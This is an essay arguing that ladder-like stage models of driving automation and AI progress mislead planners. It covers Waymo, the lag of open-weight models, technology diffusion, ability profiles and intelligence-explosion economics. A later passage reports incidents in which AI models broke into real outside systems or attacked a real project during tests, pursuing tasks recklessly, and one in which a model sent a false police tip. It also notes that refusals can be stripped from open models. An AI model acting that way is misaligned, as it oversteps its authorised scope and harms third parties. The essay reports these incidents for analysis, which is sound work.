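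SAE International states that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", so the numbers are only names and imply no ranking by merit or sophistication and no "order of deployment". In the terms used earlier, the levels are a classification and not a stage theory. Yet SAE also writes, in a note near the end of the same document, that the committee's distinctions "provide for a step-wise progression through the levels". The committee probably meant that the definitions build on one another, but a reader could easily take the phrase as a prediction.

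Manufacturers assign the level according to what they designed the feature to do, because no set of tests can establish it conclusively. A prototype robotaxi with a safety driver at the wheel counts as Level 4 if its makers intend it to work without one. A count of Level 4 projects can therefore also mislead forecasters, because it may include systems that can't yet do what they were designed to do.

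### How Google's car project skipped Level 3

Google's car project, which became Waymo, first considered a highway car that would hand control back to a person when necessary. This looked like the easiest product to build. Around 2012, the project let test users try one on roads in Silicon Valley. The car's cameras showed them napping, putting on makeup and playing with their phones at up to 56 miles per hour, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, called the findings "pretty scary", as quoted in The Drive's *Google axed autopilot feature after catching drivers sleeping behind the wheel*. He said people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them.

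Improving the software would have made this worse, because the less often a car needs help, the less attention its driver pays and the less prepared the driver is to take over. The middle levels of automation therefore had a danger of their own, even though a ladder of levels suggests that each is safer and more advanced than the last. Google stopped developing features that relied on a driver to take control in dangerous situations, and worked on cars in which everyone would be a passenger.

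Level 4 driving automation reached paying customers before Level 3 did. Waymo opened a Level 4 driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. The first car with an officially approved Level 3 feature, a Honda, went on lease in Japan five months later. Audi had announced a Level 3 feature in 2017 but never switched it on.

Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo's service was in 14 cities by September 2026. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and notes that Waymo keeps its fleet sizes secret. In October, Waymo dropped its remaining limits on who could ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to its *From the road* (2026).

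The most detailed figures come from California, where companies must report to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months before resuming at the end of July, and almost 48% of its miles from July to September carried no passenger. It reported 201 collisions in those three months, or 6.0 per million miles, counting even minor contact.

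Waymo's remote staff also still help the cars, and did so 161,824 times during the quarter, roughly once every 200 miles. Whether this affects the level depends on what the staff do. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the levels, explained the distinction in a 2021 interview with SAE International. Suppose a robotaxi gets stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. It remains at Level 4 if someone in an operations center sends it instructions and it carries them out itself, but it is at Level 3 if that person steers it past with a joystick.

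Waymo reached driverless operation without passing through Level 3, so not every company needs that stage. Its history doesn't rule out the other route, which Tesla has tried to take by improving driver assistance step by step until it becomes driverless.

### Whether the numbering contributed to deaths

Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's car project in its early years, thinks the numbering has done harm. Templeton (2018), in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, traces the problem to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. NHTSA published its own numbered levels in 2013, when most of the vehicles they described did not exist. In his view, numbering the levels turned a guess into a forecast that companies would build them in order, using the work from each level to reach the next.

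Templeton objects most to the guess that driver assistance is an early form of self-driving. Car companies specialized in driver assistance and liked the idea because it meant they were already on the right path. Most companies that set out to build driverless cars started from scratch. Templeton compares the two technologies to an escalator and an elevator, which both move people between floors but are not two levels of the same machine.

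Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, and Tesla tells its drivers to watch the road. Drivers who believe Level 2 is most of the way to a self-driving car may trust it too much and pay less attention. Templeton claims only that this plays "a small, but real role" in the fatal crashes, and he gives automakers a large share of the blame for the confusion. He adds that people who see a Tesla crash as the failure of a primitive self-driving car may turn against driverless cars that work quite differently.

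He wanted SAE and NHTSA to withdraw the numbered levels. He proposed covering driver assistance in its own document and using a separate list to sort driverless cars by where they can operate, such as highways, fast city streets or slow city streets.

His product history is partly open to dispute. He writes that a driverless shuttle, the Navia, went on sale before any Level 2 car, and he names Autopilot as the first Level 2 system. But Mercedes was selling a car that combined steering assistance with adaptive cruise control in 2013, which arguably puts Level 2 first. His broader point still holds, because the shuttle came before any Level 3 car.

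The claim about deaths is weaker, because Templeton offers no survey or experiment showing that drivers who know the levels pay less attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated one of the crashes he had in mind, in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. It found that Autopilot had steered the car towards a barrier, and that the driver failed to react because he was probably playing a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. Templeton would predict this overreliance, but the name "Autopilot" and long stretches of uneventful driving could have caused it even if the levels had no effect.

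Wendling defended the levels in her interview with SAE International, without naming Templeton. She called them a convention that could have been different but is complete and consistent, and said that people could not even argue about driving automation without it. She also stressed that the standard is for engineers and "not really aimed at the general public". She said marketing departments may invent terms such as "Level 2-Plus", but technical people know that no such level exists, and a company that promises Level 3 and delivers Level 2 risks serious liability.

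Her first point is good. Lawyers and engineers do need shared terms, and the line she draws between Levels 2 and 3 is close to the separation Templeton asked for. The 2021 edition labels the features below that line "driver support" and those above it "automated driving". The defense that the standard is only for engineers is harder to accept, because SAE International says it should be useful in fields including law, media and "public discourse".

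Both sides agree that the levels do not predict an order, and the committee, partly at Templeton's urging, had added a statement saying so before he wrote. They disagree about whether a sentence in a technical document can keep readers from inferring an order from six consecutive numbers. A disclaimer is likely to be even less effective for numbered levels of AI, which reach a much larger public through speeches and news stories.

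### Latecomers in AI

A latecomer can upset a plan without overtaking the leader if it arrives sooner than the plan assumed. In AI, the latecomers that matter most for safeguards are the developers of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access instead.

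Epoch AI, a research institute, combined scores from many tests into a single index to measure how far open models trail closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This method favored the open models, which needed to beat the older leader in only 5% of repeated re-estimates of the scores. When they had to score higher outright, the gap grew to six months.

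The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have looked more closely at hacking, and both tested GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate for its successor, GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

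| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
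| *How far behind are open models* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The CAISI lags are the time between the release of GLM-5.2 and the release of the American models that CAISI found it resembled. Half a year is a reasonable summary of the table, and six to seven months is the best current figure for hacking. The true gap may be greater. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from an earlier range of 6–10 months, while Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability had widened slightly, from three months to four.

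These developers are following the leaders, and the figures don't show them about to pass. But they have skipped the period in which a few companies control who can use an ability. A company that sells access can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and close them, or withdraw the model. Once outsiders have the weights, the developer can do none of this, and users can remove any refusals it trained into the model. GLM-5.2 had fewer refusals to remove, since CAISI found that its safeguards allowed help with developing attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with.

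A safeguard that only the leading companies use therefore gives about half a year of protection. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. With a lag of six to seven months, open models would reach the same level in October or November. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

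When Firefox's makers fix a security flaw, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study such fixes and work out how to attack browsers that didn't have them yet. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and they would have needed only one click from a victim. Restrictions at OpenAI or Anthropic can't prevent this, but Firefox's makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

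Government oversight has a similar gap. In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary framework to review certain closed models for hacking risks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework did not cover open models. The article also reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues for openness because a defense that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

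Controls at the leading companies are still worth having. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so for several months the most dangerous abilities remain with companies that can restrict them. Half a year is long enough to repair a lot of software if the work starts when the closed model appears.

### Safeguards for a stage that never comes

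If planners intend to start building a safeguard when a technology reaches a certain stage, and the technology skips that stage, nothing triggers the work. They may then never build the safeguard, even though the danger it was meant for has arisen in another way.

California's rules for traffic tickets, for example, assumed that every moving car had a driver, which would have remained true through Level 3. In August 2023, regulators allowed companies to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. Police who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had nobody to ticket. Legislators passed a law in 2024 that has let officers send a notice to the company instead since July 2026. Even careful rules about how quickly a driver must take over from a Level 3 car would not have helped.

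An AI plan can fail in the same way if it leaves the defense of hospitals and power grids to a later period, when dangerous models have spread beyond a few companies. Such a plan relies on those companies controlling access for a long time while defenders prepare, but open-weight models have cut that time to months. Planners can avoid this problem by tying the defensive work to a measured ability of AI models instead of a period.

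Kenya's central bank applied its conditions to customers' money, wherever that money was held. If it had planned to extend deposit protection village by village as bank branches opened, almost no protection would have been in place by 2009, when 70% of households were using M-Pesa.

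## Overlap: several stages at once

Kenyans who leapt to mobile money kept using cash, and M-Pesa still depends on agents who take in cash and pay it out. People often use an old technology and a new one side by side for decades, and sometimes the new one increases demand for the old.

Stages of AI progress can overlap across a society or within a single system. Across a society, some people chat with AI while others have agents do their work and a few ride in driverless taxis, so old harms continue after new ones appear. Within a single system, some abilities may be far ahead of others. A model can help prove a famous theorem and still miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph, so it is risky to infer one ability from another.

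### Horses in the railway age

Historians usually date a technology by its invention. David Edgerton prefers to date it by when people used it most. By that measure, he argues in *Creole technologies and global histories*, the age of the horse lasted well into the twentieth century.

Horse transport in Britain peaked in the early 1900s, some seventy years after the first passenger railways. The railways helped increase demand for horses, because trains carried goods between cities but horses were needed to move them between the station and the shop. In 1924 Britain's largest railway company, the London, Midland and Scottish, had about 10,000 locomotives, 10,000 horses and little more than 1,000 motor vehicles. American farms had 11 million horses in 1880 and more than 21 million in 1915, when the United States already made more motor vehicles than any other country. The German army used tanks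 throughout the Second World War, but it also went from 590,000 horses in 1939 to 1.2 million at the start of 1945.

An old technology can also return. As Soviet tractors replaced oxen on Cuban farms, the number of oxen fell from 500,000 in 1960 to 163,000 in 1990. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, Cuba bred and trained oxen again, and by the late 1990s it had 380,000, doing the work of 40,000 tractors. Similarly, letters have outlasted the telegram and survive alongside email. Edgerton's *The Shock Of The Old* gives this example and rejects the habit of dividing history into ages of electrification, motorization and computerization.

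Edgerton's figures count animals and don't show what share of the work the animals did. Railways carried most of the long-distance freight, so "the railway age" is a fair name for what was new. But the name would have been a poor guide for planning the supply of horse feed, which took up about a third of the farmland in Britain and the United States when horse numbers were at their peak.

### How long technologies take to spread

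Few countries recorded when they first used a technology. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, the economists Comin and Hobijn (2008) inferred the dates from later figures, which covered 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003.

Their method relies on the shape of the growth curve. In their model, a country that has just adopted a technology gains a lot from each new version, while later versions add proportionally less. Use therefore rises fast at first and then settles into a steady trend. Without its adjustments for income, the equation is roughly:

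```
log(use) = level + steady trend + c × log(years since adoption)
```

The natural logarithm of the years since adoption rises by 0.69 between the fifth and tenth years, but by only 0.10 between the fiftieth and fifty-fifth. A curve that is still bending sharply therefore suggests recent adoption. How much a country uses a technology affects the curve's level but not its bend, so a country isn't classed as a late adopter just because it has few telephones.

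Comin and Hobijn fitted the equation to American data first, then assumed the trend and the constant c were the same everywhere. They had enough data for 1,278 combinations of country and technology. They discarded nearly a third of these because the estimated adoption dates were more than ten years before the technology's invention, and 836 gave plausible and precise dates. Among the 836, the average lag from invention to adoption was 47 years and the median was 35. The version they published in 2010 puts the average at 45.

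The table uses the 2008 estimates. Its last column adds the average lag to the year of invention.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag, years | Average year of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 1906 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 1926 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 56 | 1891 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 1930 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 1931 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 1987 |
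| Cellphones | 1973 | 15 | 1988 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 1991 |

The car was invented sixty years after the passenger railway, but their average years of adoption are only about five years apart. The averages cover somewhat different sets of countries, so these dates are rough. Even so, many countries must have adopted trains and cars at almost the same time, and so had no separate railway age.

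The method can get individual adoption dates badly wrong. It dates Japan's adoption of steam and motor ships to 1901, although Japanese companies were running steamships in the 1870s. The equation fits Japan's figures poorly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of the country's merchant fleet.

The pattern across technologies is more reliable. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology about 4.3 years faster for every decade later it was invented. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization extended the method to 31 technologies and found that the average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

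Early adoption doesn't imply heavy use. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been adopting technologies with shorter delays relative to rich ones, but falling further behind in how much they used them. Fink and his colleagues estimate that developing economies use a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones, though the gap shows signs of narrowing for the newest technologies.

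ChatGPT is four years old, too new for a method that needs more than ten years of data. But if AI follows the general trend, shorter lags will make its stages overlap more. A country that gets chatbots, agents and household robots within a few years of one another will have to regulate all three at once, even though some of its people will use none of them.

### A grid instead of a ladder

Some published scales of AI progress allow a single system to be at several levels at once. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) present Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI as a grid. The rows show performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and the columns show generality, or the range of tasks it can do that well. The team placed example systems in the grid as of September 2023.

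| Level | Performance required | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program with simple rules | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
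| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

Level 0 is for things that aren't AI, such as calculators. The skilled adults are people who have the skill in question, so a system's English is compared only with that of fluent speakers. Physical tasks don't count. The team thought that being able to do them would make a system more general but was not a prerequisite for AGI.

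"Levels of AGI" rates a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 it rated ChatGPT Emerging overall, because ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. A single rating hides this mixture, so the paper recommended that developers publish each model's levels on different tasks.

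The grid has five grades of performance but only two of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's level depends on the number and variety of tasks it masters. A finer scale would separate a model that can only write from one that can also draw and plan, but it wouldn't show which tasks a model fails.

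### Theorems and coffee mugs

The gap between a model's best and worst abilities was very wide in late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on easy questions by researchers at Google, begins by listing some hard ones that AI had recently helped with. The list includes progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The generalized hypothesis includes the original Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

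The exam has 544 questions, some with pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers looked for questions that were simple to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and embarrassing for an AI to get wrong. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They then arranged the questions in families of four close variants and gave them to 18 models.

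The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which requires a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. On that measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. We would expect a drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

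Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), a harder visual test, found a wider gap between AI and people. Its 85 puzzles include counting tangled loops and connected shapes. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of them, while three people averaged 96.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the 10.6% score may already be out of date.

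The tests show that success at very hard problems doesn't guarantee success at easy ones. We expect it to because people who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones too. People do make careless mistakes, but someone who can follow a proof about prime numbers can almost certainly count mugs. Neither test measures how often AI fails in ordinary use, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that some model had failed.

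### A profile of abilities

An alternative to levels is to measure each ability separately and publish all the scores. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests rely on, and adapted human tests for AI. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

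GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60%. Both models did well on general knowledge and on reading and writing, but scored about zero for storing long-term memories. No stage in a stage model fits a system that has a specialist's knowledge but can't remember yesterday's conversation.

Each ability contributes a tenth of the total, so a high score on one can offset the absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that an AI with 90% for speed and nothing for long-term memory storage still gets nine points out of a hundred from those two abilities. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything new should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses the same problem by recalculating the total with different kinds of average, some of which penalize weak abilities more.

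Suppose one system scores 50% on all ten abilities, and another scores 100% on five and zero on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 50%, but the geometric mean is 50% for the first and zero for the second. Neither average is much use for safety planning without the individual scores, since the second system could be far more dangerous.

Google DeepMind has itself moved towards profiles. Three of the people behind the Levels of AGI also worked on *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, attention and social cognition. The team proposes giving the same tests to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plotting the percentage of people the AI beats on each faculty. So far the team has published profiles only for imaginary systems. It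 found large gaps in the available tests, especially for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

Profiles also leave out how much a system does on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the definition by Hendrycks and his colleagues excludes autonomy. A chatbot and an agent built on the same model could have identical profiles, though only the agent can delete someone's files.

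### Agents arrived early

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on its own scale, outside the grid. They argued that better abilities make more autonomy possible, but people still decide how much to allow. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, for example, a driving instructor will want one that doesn't. For each level of autonomy, they estimated how capable AI would have to be for that level to work, and gave examples of the risks it would introduce.

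| Autonomy | Ability that makes it likely | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Tool | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2: Consultant | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Attachment to AI characters, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs |
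| 5: Agent | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Misalignment means an AI pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It appears in the last row of the table, next to AI that outperforms 99% of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. For general systems below the Expert level, the team expected risks to come mainly from how people used AI.

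But companies were already selling agents in 2025, when GPT-5 still couldn't store long-term memories. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

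Morris and colleagues could reply that today's agents don't belong in the last row. In defining a fully autonomous agent, they assume that it behaves as intended without constant supervision and knows when to consult a person. The agents in these incidents did neither. But if so, misalignment appeared before anyone had built the kind of agent that was expected to introduce it, which makes the timing of the risk look worse.

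It is also possible that the strongest models of 2026 had reached the Exceptional level, in which case the table was right. Nobody can check this directly, because the Levels of AGI came without a test. But weaker models caused trouble too. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, sent false information to a police website. This model is unlikely to have outperformed 99% of skilled adults on most tasks.

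The team deserves credit for foreseeing why agents might come early. They wrote that a general system's abilities would probably develop unevenly, which could allow more autonomy on the tasks it did best. Programming turned out to be one of those tasks. An agent that writes code can run it, see any errors and try again, so it can be useful long before it is good at everything.

"Levels of AGI" also warns that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety, and this warning has held up better than the paper's table. Its example is an AI that learns a lot about chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. Two systems at the same level could therefore present very different dangers, depending on which abilities came first. The 2026 incidents fit this description fairly well, since the models were better at breaking into computers than at judging whether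 they should.

Better ethical reasoning might not have been enough, however. In a separate incident at the UK's AISI, a Claude model attacked a real software project during a test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute reported that it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This didn't make attacks less frequent, although the model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system tends to do from what it can do, and recommend measuring both.

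Each of these incidents happened while the developer or a government institute was testing or using the model internally. A plan that introduced safeguards only when a company released an agent to the public would have missed all of them.

### Old risks don't leave when new ones arrive

People who think in stages may expect each stage to replace the previous stage's risks with its own. Chatbots, for instance, raised fears of propaganda and false information, while agents raise fears of hacking. A safety team with a limited budget might then move staff from the first problem to the second.

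But the first problem remains. In October 2026, a month after welcoming the world to "the AGI era", OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. Neither campaign needed an AI that could do more than write. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators had used the chatbot to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators' social media comments attracted little attention.

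Agents can also make older weaknesses more harmful. If a chatbot invents a fact, a reader may notice before acting on it. An agent that invents the same fact may use it to place an order or change a database, and its user may find out only afterwards.

Some risks do shrink. Morris and colleagues expected more capable systems to make fewer mistakes, and the scores on *Humanity's First Exam* suggest they were right, since the best models now answer nearly all the questions that earlier ones got wrong. But when mistakes become rarer, people may stop checking for them, as Google's test drivers stopped watching the road. Planners therefore have to consider each risk separately and can't dismiss a whole group of them because a new era has begun.

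### Whether stages describe the typical system

Defenders of stage models can answer that a stage is meant to describe only the typical system, or what a system does on most tasks. We say that a child can read even if she stumbles over some words, and that Britain had a railway age even though its railways still used horses. On this view, every label leaves something out, and an AI that proves theorems but miscounts mugs is a minor curiosity.

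"Levels of AGI" openly takes this approach. A system can reach a level without passing every test. Morris and colleagues expected the pass mark to be very high, though probably below 100%, and argued that the remaining failures would at some point be too unusual to matter in practice. They noted that people's abilities are uneven too, and we still call people generally intelligent.

Typical performance is a good guide for some purposes. An economist estimating how much office work AI will do next year can reasonably start from it, because a few strange failures will hardly change the total. A historian choosing a chapter title can also rely on it.

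An average score is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust a model with a particular job. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system that performs excellently on average can still be hard to use well if its users can't predict where it will fail. It cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. A manager who knew only the model's average score would have assigned it both kinds of task.

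A model's typical ability is often the wrong one to measure when planning safeguards, because attackers use whatever the model does best and accidents tend to happen where it does worst. Suppose a model is poor with pictures, average at planning and better than almost anyone at finding flaws in software. Its typical ability is unremarkable, but a hospital's IT staff still need to know about the flaws it can find.

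## Does an intelligence explosion need robots first?

A model that miscounts coffee mugs may still be very good at writing and testing software, which is most of what AI research involves. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin while robots are still clumsy. The four-stage sequence rules this out because it puts embodiment before the intelligence explosion.

### The software-only argument

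Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the case for an explosion without robots. Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, and its argument has three premises:

1. People do AI research almost entirely on computers.
2. AI will become able to do all of that research itself.
3. Better AI adds to research effort faster than new improvements become harder to find.

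If all three are true, AI progress could keep accelerating on the chips companies already own. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. Software here includes a model's design, training methods and training data, and the tools around it.

The premise about computers is the easiest to accept, because AI companies already have the chips, electricity and data-center staff that the research needs.

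If AI does take over the research, OpenAI could have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They put the range at 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a person's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research.

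### Returns to research effort

The premise about faster-growing research effort is harder to assess, because research usually gets more difficult as a field advances. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation, which in simplified form is:

```
growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β
```

A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when effort increases, and β measures how quickly progress slows as the easier improvements run out. Once AI does all the research, effort rises in proportion to software quality, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of E, with a constant c, gives:

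```
growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)
```

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, so growth speeds up when r is above 1.

The table shows one case on each side. In the fast case, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, both averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. They assumed that the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, about the present rate. The slow case is the same except that λ is 0.74.

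| Doubling of software quality | Fast case, r = 1.39 | Slow case, r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 5.4 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 6.5 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 20 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 8 years |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times better. By the end of the fast case, progress is more than ten times today's rate, so what would now take a year takes about five weeks.

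The slow case is plausible. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who made the underlying estimates, compared software progress in each area with growth in the number of people publishing papers on it. Their central values for r ran from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extended below 1, and one went as low as 0.38. Computing power was also growing rapidly in the years they studied, and some of the gains they credited to software may have depended on it, which would make their values too high. The values could also be too low, since most estimates leave out the improvements that developers make to a model after its main training run.

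Even with low returns, progress could be dramatic for a year or two. Both columns start at today's pace, so they leave out the jump that would come when a company went from thousands of researchers to millions. With r below 1, this burst would fade instead of sustaining itself, but it could still disrupt any plan that assumed steady progress.

High returns can't last forever either, because the fast case, taken literally, reaches infinite quality in a finite time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that frictions normally bend such growth into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows when that would happen in AI research. Training time would be one such friction, since the ninth doubling in the table takes about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without training a new one from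 scratch, but it's unclear how much they can improve it that way.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A researcher with a good idea still has to test it, and tests use chips. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run their tests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this would be. They gathered figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and examined how the companies' mix of researchers and computing power changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. From this they calculated an elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, researchers and computing power can largely replace each other, and if it is below 1, a shortage of one limits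 what a company can do with the other.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from the same data, depending on how they measured computing resources. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes a software explosion look possible. But an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a very large one. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because raw computing power kept getting cheaper, while the largest models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive.

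If the elasticity is below 1, a software explosion can happen only if discoveries speed up by themselves as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set one off without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong. They come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. If the ratio changed much over the decade, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it treats the number of full-size experiments as constant.

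The dispute is mainly about how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones. They can already predict some results this way, because performance improves fairly regularly as developers add data and chips. AI researchers might get better at such predictions, which would ease the bottleneck. But some methods work well only at large scale, and small experiments could miss them.

### Chips, factories and human hands

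*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought, describes three feedback loops, one in software and two involving hardware.

| Loop | What AI improves | Physical work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Models and the methods for training them | Keeping existing data centers running |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Making and testing prototypes, refitting factories |
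| Chip production | The number of chips | Building factories and power stations, supplying materials |

A company can start using a better model almost at once, but it may need years to build a chip factory, so the hardware loops would start more gradually than the software loop. They could still produce an intelligence explosion if the software loop never accelerated or soon ran out of improvements.

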